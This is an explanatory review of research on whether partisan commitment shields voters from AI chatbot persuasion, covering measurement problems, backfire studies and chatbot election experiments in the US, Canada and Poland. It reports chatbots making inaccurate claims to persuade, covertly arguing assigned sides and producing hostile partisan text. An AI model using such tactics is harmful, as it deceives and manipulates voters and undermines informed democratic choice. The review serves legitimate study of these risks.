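# Does partisan commitment protect people from AI-tailored persuasion, or endanger them?

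## What is partisan commitment, and what would count as protection?

Partisan commitment is a person's attachment to a political party or candidate. Campaigners and researchers often assume that committed people are hard to persuade because they have already picked a side. AI chatbots are a new test of that assumption because they can argue for a candidate or policy and adjust their case to the person they are talking to. These chatbots are built on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce fluent replies. Tailored persuasion is persuasion fitted to the individual, either by using a stored profile or by responding to what the person says. Personalization is narrower and means giving the persuader data about the person, such as party, age or values.

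Whether partisan commitment protects people from AI-tailored persuasion depends on what commitment means and what people need protection from, and studies differ on both.

### Which side, and how firmly

Partisan commitment has a direction (which side) and a strength (how firmly). The standard American survey question measures both. According to *Party Identification*, from the University of Michigan's social-science data archive, ICPSR, interviewers ask people whether they consider themselves Democrats, Republicans or independents. They then ask those who name a party whether they are strong or not very strong supporters, and ask independents whether they feel closer to either party. The answers produce seven categories, from strong Democrat to strong Republican. A person's side of the scale gives the direction, and their distance from the middle gives the strength. Apart from pure independents,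 there are three levels of strength: leaners (independents who feel closer to one party), weak partisans and strong partisans.

The scheme assumes two parties. Block, Stevenson and Lee (2026) ask what strength and direction mean where a voter can feel some attachment to several parties. American findings may therefore not carry over to multiparty countries.

Even in the United States, being a strong partisan does not necessarily mean being hostile to the other party or ideologically extreme. Bankert and Zingher (2026), in *Partisan Hearts, Polarized Minds?*, surveyed 1,003 Americans and measured partisan strength with both the three levels above and a longer scale of partisan identity, which includes items on whether criticism of one's party feels like a personal insult. Strength on the three-level measure correlated with hostility to the other party at only 0.11 to 0.15, accounting for about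 2 percent of the variation in hostility. The correlation was higher in the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey with better sampling, but still reached only 0.31 in 2024. In the same 2024 survey, just 17.2 percent of strong partisans placed themselves in one of the most extreme ideological categories.

In Bankert and Zingher's data, weak partisans felt warmer toward the other party than leaners did, so hostility does not rise steadily with partisan strength. Yet *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment on AI persuasion, counts people at the two ends of a six-point party scale as strong partisans and combines leaners and weak partisans as the comparison group. This simplification is reasonable, but it pools people who may respond differently to the other side.

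### Commitment is not the same as a strong opinion

A person can be a firm Democrat and have only a vague view of rent control. Attitude strength describes a particular opinion, including how extreme, certain and personally important it is, and how well it resists change. In *Attitude Strength*, Petty, Siev and Briñol (2023) review several decades of research. They report that strong attitudes are usually defined by their consequences, as attitudes that are "durable and impactful". They also conclude that the components of strength are best treated separately. Extremity is where an opinion sits on the scale, certainty is how confident a person is in it, importance is how much the person cares about it, and knowledge is what the person actually knows about the matter.

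If strong attitudes are defined partly by their resistance to change, then it is true by definition that they resist persuasion. A useful study has to measure how certain people are of their attitudes, or how important those attitudes are to them, before trying to persuade them, and then see whose attitudes change.

*A Network Perspective on Attitude Strength* (Dalege, Borsboom and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who both like Donald Trump and judge him charismatic, honest and competent. Bob's judgments are only loosely linked, so when he learns of a mistake by Trump, he can mark him down on competence without changing the others. Alice's are tightly linked, so she has to dismiss the news as unreliable or revise her other judgments too. The two could give Trump the same score on a survey and still react differently to the same argument.

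Researchers often use one of these traits as a stand-in for another, which can reverse a result. In the experiments that Petty and colleagues review, certainty made people harder to persuade when their feelings on a subject were all of one kind, but easier to persuade when their feelings were mixed. People who identified strongly with their party were less open than others to a message that argued only the opposing case, but more open than others to one that first granted a good point on their own side. Certainty is also a poor guide to knowledge. In one experiment, researchers gave students a quiz rigged to be easy or very hard and told them that their score showed how much they had thought about a message. Students who took the easy quiz became more certain of their opinions, though they had thought no harder than the others.

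### How researchers measure persuasion

Most of the AI evidence comes from randomized survey experiments, and the largest uses the usual design. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked 76,977 British adults to rate their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100. They then randomly assigned participants either to talk to a chatbot instructed to persuade them or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards, everyone rated the position again. The treatment effect is the average difference in final opinion between the two groups. Because assignment was random, the groups should otherwise differ only by chance.

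A moderator is a prior trait or belief that makes the treatment effect larger or smaller. Suppose 400 people support a candidate, half of them weakly attached and half strongly. Within each half, a coin toss sends some to a chatbot that argues for the rival and the others to a chatbot that talks about gardening. All of them then rate their own candidate from 0 to 100, with these invented results:

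| | After gardening chat | After persuasive chat | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak partisans | 70 | 62 | −8 |
| Strong partisans | 90 | 87 | −3 |

The average effect is −5.5 points, which doesn't match the effect in either group. Partisan strength is a moderator here because the effect differs by 5 points between the groups. Strong partisans still moved toward the message, but less. If they had finished at 93 after the persuasive chat, that would be backfire, meaning that they moved away from the message and held their original belief more strongly than they would have without the chat.

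The table is limited evidence about the effect of commitment itself, because people were randomly assigned to chatbots but not to levels of partisanship. Strong partisans may also be older or follow the news more closely, and any of those differences could explain the results. Survey results may also not carry over to ordinary life. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which the persuasion had little effect, even though many more people in the treated group had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side.

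### Two ways to be wrong about people at the end of the scale

Committed people tend to give answers near 0 or 100, and both ends of a scale cause trouble.

A ceiling effect occurs when a scale cannot register a change because people are already at the top of it. If someone already rates a candidate 100 out of 100 and a chatbot praises that candidate, the rating cannot rise, even if the person becomes fonder or angrier. A study would then record no change in people whose views had hardened. Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, ran into this problem when they asked people about the issues they cared about most. Many were already at the top of the scales for strength and certainty, so the researchers built longer measures with more room at the top. In part of their work, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues instead chose issues with moderate initial support.

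Ceilings also complicate comparisons between opponents and supporters. Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 9.4 points overall and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the position. Some of this gap may arise only because opponents have more room to move, so it doesn't by itself show that they are easier to persuade. On a 100-point scale, someone who starts at 90 can rise only 10 points, while someone who starts at 20 can rise 80.

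Regression to the mean creates the opposite error, making the most committed people look more persuaded than they were. A survey answer reflects both a person's usual view and their mood at the time. Some people who answer 100 would normally say 94, and many of them will give a lower answer the next time even if nobody has tried to persuade them. Suppose strong partisans who began at 100 finish at 92 after the persuasive chat, while similar people finish at 94 after the gardening chat. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the full 8-point drop to the chatbot, but the treatment effect is the 2-point difference between the groups.

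Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*, showed that regression to the mean can look like conformity. They had 13 students rate 280 faces and told them that a group rating was on the screen but invisible to them. A computer had assigned these ratings. When the students rated the faces again half an hour later, the standard analysis showed them conforming to the ratings they had never seen. The effect disappeared once Yu and Chen took the initial ratings into account. The sample is tiny, but the problem is arithmetic, so a large sample isn't needed to show it. The same noise can also look like backfire. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, corrected 21 false claims and found that apparent backfire was most common on the claims that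 people rated least consistently from one time to the next. No claim backfired more among people who saw the correction than among people who rated it twice without seeing one.

Epstein (2025) used three surveys that questioned the same people twice and found that answers near one end of a scale tend to drift away from that end by more than regression to the mean can explain, so noise may not be the only cause. A control group accounts for both regression to the mean and this extra drift, provided that people are compared with others who started at the same place.

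### Moving little is not always bias

Suppose a study has handled all of this properly and strong partisans still move less. It would be easy to call them closed-minded. Bayesian updating, the standard account of how a reasoner should learn from evidence, explains why that can be unfair. A person starts with a prior, the probability they give a claim before the news arrives. The evidence counts for as much as it is more likely to turn up if the claim is true than if it is false. The result is the posterior, the probability they should hold afterwards. In terms of odds:

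posterior odds = prior odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a report that a candidate accepted a bribe is four times as likely to appear if the bribe happened as if it didn't. A voter who thought the bribe was 50 percent likely goes to 80 percent, a rise of 30 points. A loyal supporter who began at 5 percent has odds of 1 to 19, which become 4 to 19, or about 17 percent, a rise of 12 points. The supporter moved less than half as far, even though both voters multiplied their odds by four and so gave the report the same weight.

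A voter would be biased if they gave the report less weight because it was unwelcome. This is motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether it supports a conclusion one wants to keep. An observer can't easily tell it from correct updating, because a supporter may also have good grounds to distrust the source, which would make the report weaker evidence. A small treatment effect among committed people could therefore reflect a firm prior, justified distrust or a refusal to listen. Even a voter who updates correctly may have had no good reason to start at 5 percent.

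### Protection from what?

A persuasive AI could harm voters by using misleading arguments to convert them, by making their existing views more extreme, or by using false claims to mobilize them.

Misleading conversion, the danger most people have in mind, concerns opposed voters, who start out against the candidate or position the AI argues for. In the most persuasive set-ups that Hackenburg and colleagues identified, 29.7 percent of the chatbot's checkable claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0 percent in the average set-up. Still, most of the claims across their experiments were accurate, and people who changed their minds may well have learned something. A smaller effect among strong partisans could therefore mean either that they were less deceived or that they were less willing to take in true information.

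Resisting a true argument cannot count as protection. Imagine two voters who each hear one sound argument and one false one. The first ignores both. The second moves 8 points on the sound argument and 2 on the false one. In an experiment that used only the false argument, the first voter would look better protected, but that voter ignores sound arguments too and will hold on to a mistaken belief as firmly as a correct one. Protection is the difference between how a person responds to good arguments and to bad ones. To detect it, a study has to vary both the quality of the argument and the listener's partisan loyalty.

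Aligned voters, who already support the candidate or position the AI argues for, are in danger of being pushed further. Resistance to the other side doesn't protect them, because the AI is arguing for their own side. The harm is also easy to miss, because a supporter who already scores 100 on a 100-point scale can't score higher. The change may instead show up as greater certainty or as dislike of opponents. Bankert and Zingher found that this dislike is only loosely tied to partisan strength, so a study would have to measure it separately.

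Mobilization on false grounds can happen without any change of opinion, as when someone who already favors a cause hears something untrue about it and signs a petition, donates or votes as a result. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots urge British adults to sign real petitions on subjects from facial recognition to child poverty. Compared with a neutral chat, the conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. In an exploratory analysis, the effect on opinions was concentrated among people who did not already support the petition, while the effect on action was concentrated among those who did. A check indicated that ceiling effects did not explain this difference. Signing takes little effort, the participants were paid to take part, and the experiments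 were not designed to compare true grounds with false ones. Still, loyalty that protects a voter from the rival side's chatbot may make the same voter more likely to act on a false claim from their own side's chatbot.

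## Do arguments against committed people backfire?

If arguing with loyal voters made them more loyal, partisan commitment would protect them well from a chatbot arguing for the rival candidate, because its arguments would strengthen the support they were meant to weaken. The reason to expect this backfire is the theory of motivated reasoning, which explains how an unwelcome argument could strengthen a belief.

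### How an argument could strengthen a belief

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, start from the idea that people reasoning about politics want both to be right and to keep the conclusion they already hold. Motivated reasoning occurs when the second desire is stronger than the first.

Taber and Lodge argue that most political names and topics carry a stored like or dislike, which comes to mind before any facts do. They call this hot cognition. For example, someone who hears the name Hillary Clinton feels warm or hostile before remembering that she was a senator and a first lady.

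The feeling then determines how closely the person examines the argument. People accept a welcome argument more or less at face value, but they check an unwelcome one for faults and argue back, searching their memory for objections. Most of what they find supports the view they already hold, so they may end up with more reasons for it in mind than when they started. Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, use this last step to explain backfire. In their account, people who argue back hard enough end up reporting a more extreme opinion than they otherwise would have.

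Harsh scrutiny alone cannot make an argument backfire. A voter who finds fault with every argument from the other side, and gives them all zero weight, keeps the same view. In this account, the voter moves away from the message only if considering it also brings to mind reasons for their own view. So although a lot of evidence shows that people judge the other side's arguments harshly, it doesn't show that those arguments backfire.

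People can resist arguments without meaning to. Taber and Lodge think most people try to be fair and fail. Both pairs of researchers also accept that strong enough evidence can eventually overcome this resistance, which is the idea behind a tipping point.

### The studies that made the case

*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) describes the classic experiment, which Lord, Ross and Lepper published in 1979. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and picked 48 with firm and consistent views, half in favor and half against. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the pro-deterrence study as 3.1 points better conducted than the other, while opponents rated the anti-deterrence study 1.8 points better.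 Reading both studies, along with criticisms and replies, apparently moved the two groups further apart, as supporters said they had become 1.5 points more favorable to the death penalty and opponents said they had become 1.7 points less favorable.

The timing of the divergence fits the theory well. When students had seen only a study's headline result, both groups said they had moved toward it. Most of the divergence appeared after they read the methods and criticisms, which gave them material to argue with.

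Taber and Lodge were not satisfied with this evidence, because the students had only reported how much they thought they had changed. Researchers who measured attitudes before and after had mostly failed to find the effect. Kuhn and Lao (1996) concluded in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* that people do actually shift from a moderate to an extreme position after reading mixed evidence, but not often. Taber and Lodge suspected that the arguments in those studies had been too dull to provoke anyone, so they took theirs from real interest groups, including the National Rifle Association.

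In two laboratory studies at Stony Brook University, 126 and 136 students rated arguments about gun control and affirmative action, four on each side, after being told to put their feelings aside. Students who knew a lot about politics, or felt strongly about the issue, generally rated their own side's arguments as stronger. They also spent 25 to 50 percent longer on opposing arguments, and the thoughts that students wrote down in the second study show that they used the time mostly to find fault. When students could choose whose arguments to read, the most knowledgeable third chose their own side 70 to 75 percent of the time.

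Taber and Lodge also measured attitudes with six questions before and after each task. Among the most knowledgeable third of those who rated arguments about affirmative action, positions became about 27 percent more extreme. Regression to the mean can't explain this, because it pulls extreme answers toward the middle. But every participant read arguments on both sides, and there was no comparison group that read nothing. The hardening could have come from the supporting arguments or from thinking about the subject, and neither would be backfire.

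Nyhan and Reifler fixed that problem by randomly assigning the unwelcome information. In the fall of 2005 they gave 130 undergraduates a mock news article about a speech in which President Bush defended the Iraq war. Some copies included a correction describing the Duelfer Report, which had documented that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction before the invasion. All the students then rated their agreement with the statement that Iraq had such weapons but Saddam Hussein hid or destroyed them just before American forces arrived. Agreement was higher with the correction among conservatives (64 percent, versus 32 percent without it) and lower among everyone else (13 percent, versus 22 percent).

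That result made backfire famous, but it comes from 33 conservatives. The wording of the statement is also a problem. A person who was certain the weapons had existed could accept that nobody found them and conclude that Saddam had hidden them. The researchers would then count that person as more misinformed than before.

When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the Iraq experiment in the spring of 2006, with a simpler article and a simpler question, the result reversed, and the correction made conservatives more likely to believe that Iraq had no such weapons. They suggest the wording may have mattered, or that conservatives cared less about the war by then and had followed the Bush administration in defending it on other grounds. Nyhan (2021) counts backfire effects in two of the five original studies.

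### Larger studies that did not find it

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested for backfire on a much larger scale. Poynter (2016), a journalism institute's news site, reported on an early draft in which they showed 8,100 people corrections to politicians' claims on 36 topics. They found backfire on only one topic, the Iraqi weapons, and even there it depended on how they phrased the correction. Velez and Liu report that by the time Wood and Porter published in 2019, they had tested 52 issues on more than 10,000 people in five experiments and had failed to reproduce the effect.

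Guess and Coppock reran the 1979 death penalty experiment. They gave 118 people the same mix of evidence, asked the same questions, and got a larger version of the same pattern. Supporters said they had moved 2.58 points further in favor, and opponents said they had moved 3.06 points further against. But Guess and Coppock had also randomly assigned other participants to read only supporting studies, only opposing studies, or studies that reached no verdict. When they compared these groups, they found that both supporters and opponents had moved toward whichever evidence they had read. The 1979 result is therefore easy to repeat, but it doesn't show backfire, because people say their views have hardened even when a proper comparison shows that they haven't.

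In Guess and Coppock's experiment on the minimum wage, which shows more clearly how partisans respond, both parties moved in the direction the videos argued for. Videos arguing for a higher minimum wage raised the hourly wage that Democrats preferred by about $1.51 and that Republicans preferred by about $0.80. Videos arguing against it lowered the preferred wage by about $1.38 among Democrats and $1.05 among Republicans. In a third experiment, on gun control, they did find a weak sign of backfire in one subgroup, but these were people who thought the issue unimportant, whereas the theory of motivated reasoning predicts backfire among people who care about it. The sign disappeared when they adjusted for the number of comparisons.

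Coppock's 2023 book, *Persuasion in Parallel*, collected many such experiments. According to Velez and Liu's summary, people shifted their views in the direction of the evidence by about the same amount, whatever their initial views. The experiments didn't tell people which positions each party favored, but other researchers found that messages lost little of their effect even when people learned that their own party's leader disagreed.

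Arguing with committed people can feel useless partly because people on both sides may move in the same direction, which leaves the gap between them unchanged. Imagine that a Democrat wants a minimum wage of $15 and a Republican wants $9, and both watch a video that moves them up by a dollar. They are still six dollars apart, so someone who looked only at the gap would think the video had failed, although it persuaded both of them. An AI that talks to millions of voters could shift each side slightly in the same way, so a stable gap between the parties doesn't show that anyone resisted.

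### When moving apart is not bias

People sometimes disagree more after seeing the same evidence. Motivated reasoning can cause this, but so can trusting different sources, even when they all follow Bayes' rule.

Take two newspapers. The *Herald* reports that a new health law raises costs, and the *Gazette* reports that it lowers them. Anna thinks the *Herald* gets such questions right 80 percent of the time and that the *Gazette* might as well toss a coin. Ben thinks the reverse. Anna starts out 60 percent sure that the law raises costs and Ben starts at 40 percent. Using the odds formula from the previous section:

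Anna: (60 ÷ 40) × (0.8 ÷ 0.2) × (0.5 ÷ 0.5) = 6, or about 86 percent

Ben: (40 ÷ 60) × (0.5 ÷ 0.5) × (0.2 ÷ 0.8) = 1/6, or about 14 percent

The two readers began 20 points apart and ended more than 70 points apart, although both read the same two newspapers and did the arithmetic correctly. One of them may well be wrong about which newspaper to trust, but they made that mistake earlier, and it doesn't show that they distorted the new evidence to suit themselves.

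Distrust explains much less well why a single message would push someone away from its conclusion. If Ben thinks the *Herald* is no more reliable than a coin toss, its report should leave his odds unchanged. For the report to push him the other way, he has to believe that the *Herald* is more likely to say costs are rising when they are falling than when they are rising. People may think that of a habitual liar, but it goes well beyond ordinary distrust. Nyhan and Reifler made the same point about the conservatives in their study, who should have ignored the correction if they simply distrusted the press. In their second round, they attributed the articles to either the *New York Times* or Fox News and detected no difference in how the corrections worked.

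Kim (2025), in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, adds values and knowledge as two more innocent reasons for rejecting an argument. Taber and Lodge's materials included the argument that handgun accidents kill very few small children. A supporter of gun control may reject it because those few children matter more to them than gun rights do, even if they don't care whether their side wins. A cancer specialist who dismisses a news story about a herbal cure does so because they know enough about cancer to doubt it, not to protect a cherished belief.

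Taber and Lodge grant that an attitude someone has thought about for years may deserve more trust than a new claim from an opponent with something to gain. Finding that people scrutinize opposing claims more harshly therefore won't settle the question.

To tell motivated reasoning from honest distrust, a researcher has to vary the motive. The researcher would take people with the same knowledge, values and trust in the source, give some of them a stronger desire to defend their side, and show everyone the same message. If the two groups responded differently, the desire caused the difference. Most of the older studies randomized only the information or nothing at all.

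### Did the studies pick the wrong beliefs?

Defenders of motivated reasoning have a good reply to the failed replications. The theory is about beliefs that people are invested in, and a researcher who picks a topic from the news doesn't know whether a given participant cares about it. Nyhan and Reifler's own data give this reply some weak support. According to Velez and Liu, the correction in the second Iraq experiment still backfired among conservatives who named Iraq as the country's most important issue, although Nyhan and Reifler examined this subgroup after the fact.

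In *The Fairest Test*, an essay about the project, Velez describes the motive for testing this reply. Velez trained at Stony Brook in the tradition of Taber and Lodge but, while studying misinformation, kept finding that people moved toward the evidence. The obvious objections were that the beliefs were not worth defending and the messages were not heated enough. Answering them required a different argument for each participant. Writing these by hand was impractical, but GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, could write them while participants waited.

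In each experiment, Velez and Liu asked people to name an issue they cared deeply about and say where they stood. The model turned each answer into a survey question and wrote arguments about it. The answers covered 66 topics, and no topic accounted for more than a quarter of them.

The first experiment, in the fall of 2022, had 1,782 usable participants. Velez and Liu randomly gave them four one-sentence arguments for their position, four against it, or two of each, and asked them to write down their thoughts. They also told some participants to be fair-minded and others to think about what the arguments meant to them given their existing beliefs. Participants showed signs of motivated reasoning, dismissing or attacking about 9 percent of the supporting arguments but 25 percent of the opposing ones. Yet their positions didn't harden. On a seven-point scale, people who read opposing arguments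 differed by less than 0.03 points from people who read supporting ones. Certainty barely changed either, except that it fell by 0.88 points out of 100 among people who read a mixture and had not been told to be fair-minded.

That null result may partly reflect a ceiling effect, since participants' certainty averaged 97 out of 100 at the start. Participants may also have wanted their two answers to match, since they gave both in one sitting.

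In the second experiment, Velez and Liu measured attitudes a week before showing anyone an argument, and measured certainty with seven questions. They also asked about an issue that each participant did not feel strongly about, which let them check whether the core beliefs were deeply held. The core beliefs seemed to be. About three quarters of participants had held their view on the core issue for more than four years, and 81 percent gave exactly the same rating a week later, compared with 44 percent on the minor issue. Opposing arguments again had no clear effect on how strongly people agreed with their core position. Among people told to be fair-minded, those who read opposing arguments were slightly less certain than those who read supporting ones, by about 0.17 points on a nine-point scale. Supporting arguments might have caused this gap by raising certainty, but an exploratory analysis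 indicated that it came from people becoming less certain after reading the other side.

In the third experiment, in December 2022, they recruited 2,000 people from a different survey company and replaced the short arguments with a full paragraph. They told the model to write a passionate but civil rebuttal that strongly disagreed with the participant. A control group read an unrelated text. The rebuttal lowered agreement with the core position by 0.51 points on the seven-point scale, a fairly large effect for one paragraph about a belief people had named as dear to them. It had no effect on the main measure of certainty. In an exploratory analysis, people who knew more about politics softened more, whereas Taber and Lodge had found such people the most likely to harden.

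In the fourth experiment, in October 2023, Velez and Liu switched to a hostile tone, telling the model to be emotionally charged and to directly attack what the person had said. One participant who wanted free public college read that the idea was "absolutely absurd" and that it was time to stop expecting handouts. This time, Velez and Liu also used the two longer measures they had built to avoid ceiling effects. Extremity measures how much people would sacrifice for their position, and defense measures whether they would stand up for it in situations such as a public interview or a campus speech. Among 2,017 participants, the hostile paragraph raised extremity by 0.18 points and defense by 0.19, the first hardening of positions in the series.

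Both the tone and the measures had changed, so either could have caused the hardening. To separate the two, the fifth experiment randomly assigned 1,922 people to a hostile paragraph, a calmer one or an unrelated text, and used the new measures for all of them. The calmer paragraph lowered defense by 0.22 points and had no reliable effect on extremity. The hostile paragraph raised extremity by 0.20 points, much as before, but this time it did not change defense.

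The table below shows Velez and Liu's results. The strength column gives agreement with the position in experiments 1 to 3 and extremity in experiments 4 and 5. The certainty column gives certainty in experiments 1 to 3 and defense in experiments 4 and 5.

| Experiment | What participants read | Strength | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short, calm arguments | No clear change | No clear change |
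| 2 | Short, calm arguments | No clear change | Fell |
| 3 | Forceful but civil paragraph | Fell | No clear change |
| 4 | Hostile paragraph | Rose | Rose |
| 5 | Calmer paragraph | No clear change | Fell |
| 5 | Hostile paragraph | Rose | No clear change |

Calm arguments never hardened people's views on average, even on the issues they cared about most. This is strong evidence against the defenders' reply, because Velez and Liu tested conditions in which backfire should have been likely. The evidence that hostile arguments harden people's views is weaker. Hardening appeared on three of four measures, and in the fifth experiment the hostile paragraph's effect on extremity was only 0.11 points larger than the calmer paragraph's, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

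It is also unclear whether people's beliefs hardened. Someone who has just read an insult may be more willing to make sacrifices for a cause because they are angry, without being any surer that the cause is right. Velez and Liu similarly suggest that people may respond in the tone in which they are addressed. That would differ from the process Taber and Lodge describe, because it doesn't require people to search their memory for supporting reasons.

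Velez and Liu used old models, GPT-3 for the first two experiments and GPT-3.5 for the rest. Raters judged GPT-3's opposing arguments to be about as persuasive as human ones, so the early null results probably weren't caused by bad writing. But each participant got a fixed text they couldn't reply to, and learned only afterwards that a machine had written it. A current chatbot can answer objections for as long as the person keeps talking, and the person usually knows it is a machine.

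More recent work by the same group suggests that an argument's target matters more than its force. In a study that Liu lists as forthcoming in the *American Political Science Review*, people told a language model about an issue they cared deeply about and the belief central to their view of it. Counterarguments against that central belief changed their attitudes more, and for longer, than counterarguments against a relevant belief they had not mentioned. This counts against the idea that backfire protects people's deepest commitments, because arguments against a central belief should then be the most likely to backfire.

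### Hostility around the argument

Velez and Liu varied how hostile the argument was. Kim also varied how hostile people felt before they read it, which comes closer to changing the motive itself.

Kim's first experiment tested partisans under calm conditions. In May 2016, 1,514 Americans read either an unrelated text or an article, with strong or weak evidence, on whether the Affordable Care Act (Obamacare) was raising or lowering health costs. Kim chose costs because Democrats and Republicans said they cared about them equally, so different values were unlikely to explain any difference in their responses. Both groups moved toward the conclusion of the article they read, even when it went against their party, and on average the articles narrowed the gap in their attitudes toward the law by about 4 percentage points. Strong evidence moved people further than weak evidence, but weak evidence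 didn't make their responses more partisan. Most of the effects had faded when Kim checked about 80 and 160 days later, and people had forgotten welcome facts as readily as unwelcome ones.

The second experiment, with 4,506 people in August 2018, added hostility in two ways. Before reading, some partisans wrote about why they were dissatisfied with their own party, while others wrote about why they preferred it and disliked the other party. The articles came in a civil version and a version with the same facts plus insults, such as calling Republicans in Washington "idiotic".

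Among people who had criticized their own party in a writing task and read a civil article, unwelcome information moved attitudes about 6 percentage points toward the message, and welcome information moved them about 4. When the writing task, insults in the article or both introduced hostility, unwelcome information moved attitudes only about 3 points toward the message, while welcome information moved them about 7. Democrats and Republicans therefore ended up further apart after reading the same article.

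This is some of the best evidence that motivated reasoning is real. The writing tasks were assigned at random, so the groups should have had the same knowledge and values on average, and some of them read the same polite article in favor of the health law. Republicans who had first criticized their own party moved 6 points toward the law after reading it, while those who had first written about disliking Democrats did not move. Kim's simulation of how unbiased Bayesians would have responded matched people's behavior well in the calm condition but badly in the hostile ones.

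The effect of the insults is harder to interpret. A reader may reasonably think that a writer who calls people idiots is less likely to be careful with facts, and so discount the article. But that can't fully explain the effect, because hostility made welcome information more persuasive.

Kim found resistance but no backfire, even under hostile conditions. Unwelcome information still moved people an average of 3 points toward the message. But Kim recruited participants through an online marketplace for paid tasks, studied mainly one law, and measured the effects of hostility only once, right after people read the article. The results still fit the other evidence that calm disagreement persuades committed people a little, and that hostility reduces this effect or may reverse it when the hostility targets a belief they hold dear.

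### What this means for a polite chatbot

Commercial chatbots are polite unless someone instructs them otherwise, and Velez and Liu got hostile paragraphs only by asking for them. Researchers have found hardening with any consistency only when the arguments were hostile, so committed voters can't rely on backfire to protect them from a chatbot that argues politely for the rival candidate. Any protection must come from changing their views less than other voters do, and the results in Kim's calm condition suggest that they may not.

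A chatbot's politeness is not always enough to persuade people, because they bring their own hostility to the conversation. Republicans in Kim's study ignored a civil article after spending a few minutes writing about what they disliked in the other party. Voters who open a chatbot in the last week of a bitter campaign may be similarly hostile, and a polite argument for the other side may then have little effect on them. Experiments that recruit calm people for a survey could therefore overstate how persuasive the same chatbot would be during an election.

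Chatbots are also polite only by default. GPT-3.5 wrote the hostile paragraphs with OpenAI's content filters switched on, so operators can get hostile text if they want it. They would most likely want it to stir up supporters, since hostility in Kim's experiment made arguments for people's own side more persuasive and arguments for the other side less so. A chatbot that mocks the other party may therefore persuade voters who already support its side more than a civil one would.

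## Can an AI turn voters against the candidate they support?

Most of the experiments so far concerned policies, such as the minimum wage or a health law. Candidates are a harder case, because partisan commitment is partly an attachment to them and because voters in a national campaign have usually heard a lot about them. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots in three national elections and on one state ballot measure. The chatbots moved voters toward candidates they opposed, slightly in the United States and a good deal more in Canada and Poland. It is much harder to tell whether firm supporters moved less than lukewarm ones.

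### How the experiments worked

In late August and early September 2024, Lin and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans from two online survey platforms, 1,259 who preferred Kamala Harris and 1,047 who preferred Donald Trump. Participants rated their preference from 0 (strongly Harris) to 100 (strongly Trump) and rated how likely they were to vote. Roughly half then picked the policy issue that mattered most to them, and the rest picked a personal quality, such as integrity or competence. They all wrote a few sentences about why their choice mattered and how the candidates compared.

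Lin and colleagues then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for Harris or one that argued for Trump. Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and could search the web. The researchers gave them the person's ratings and written answers from the start and instructed them to be respectful and fact-based. When one participant worried about open borders, for example, the pro-Harris chatbot called the worry understandable, denied that Harris supported open borders and described her plans for border technology. Each conversation had three rounds of messages and took about eight minutes.

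The experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland followed the same plan, except that everyone discussed a policy issue. The 1,530 Canadians talked to a chatbot arguing for either Mark Carney, the Liberal leader, or Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader. The 2,118 Poles talked to one arguing for either Rafał Trzaskowski, the mayor of Warsaw, or his more right-wing rival Karol Nawrocki. Lin and colleagues used GPT and DeepSeek models in both countries, plus a Llama model in Canada, and found no significant difference in how persuasive the models were.

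None of the election experiments included a neutral conversation. Lin and colleagues compared people who talked to one candidate's chatbot with people who talked to the rival's. The gap between the two groups combines the effects of both chatbots, which pushed people in opposite directions, so it is larger than the effect of either one alone.

### How far preferences moved

After the conversations, the gap between the two groups was 2.9 points in the United States, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. If the two chatbots in each country were equally persuasive, each one moved the average person by about 1.4 points in the United States and about 5 points in the other two countries. In the United States, talking about policy worked better than talking about personal qualities, with estimated gaps of about 3.8 and 1.9 points in the regression.

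A shift of a few points may not change anyone's vote, since a Trump supporter who goes from 100 to 98 will probably still vote for him. Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The share of Americans choosing Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher among those who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot than among those who had talked to the pro-Trump one. The share choosing Trump was 2.2 points higher among those who had talked to the pro-Trump chatbot. The corresponding differences were 8.4 points for Carney and 9.8 for Poilievre in Canada, and 9.5 for Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Nawrocki in the first round of the Polish election. Most people kept their original choice, but differences of this size could decide a close election if they lasted and a campaign could reach enough voters.

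Attachment to a party seems to have been more stable than preference for a candidate, at least in the United States. Americans felt about the same toward Democrats and Republicans whichever chatbot they had talked to. A Trump supporter could move slightly toward Harris without feeling warmer toward her party. But in Canada, people felt 2 to 4 points warmer toward a party after talking to a chatbot that supported its leader than after talking to one that supported the rival leader. Poles felt about 5 points warmer toward the voters of the candidate their chatbot had supported.

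### Did opposed voters move more than aligned voters?

Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, an account from Cornell University, that in conversations about policy, the pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters 3.9 points toward Harris, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters 1.51 points toward Trump. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved about 10 points. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by two of the paper's referees, also report that the chatbots had more success with opposed voters than with existing supporters.

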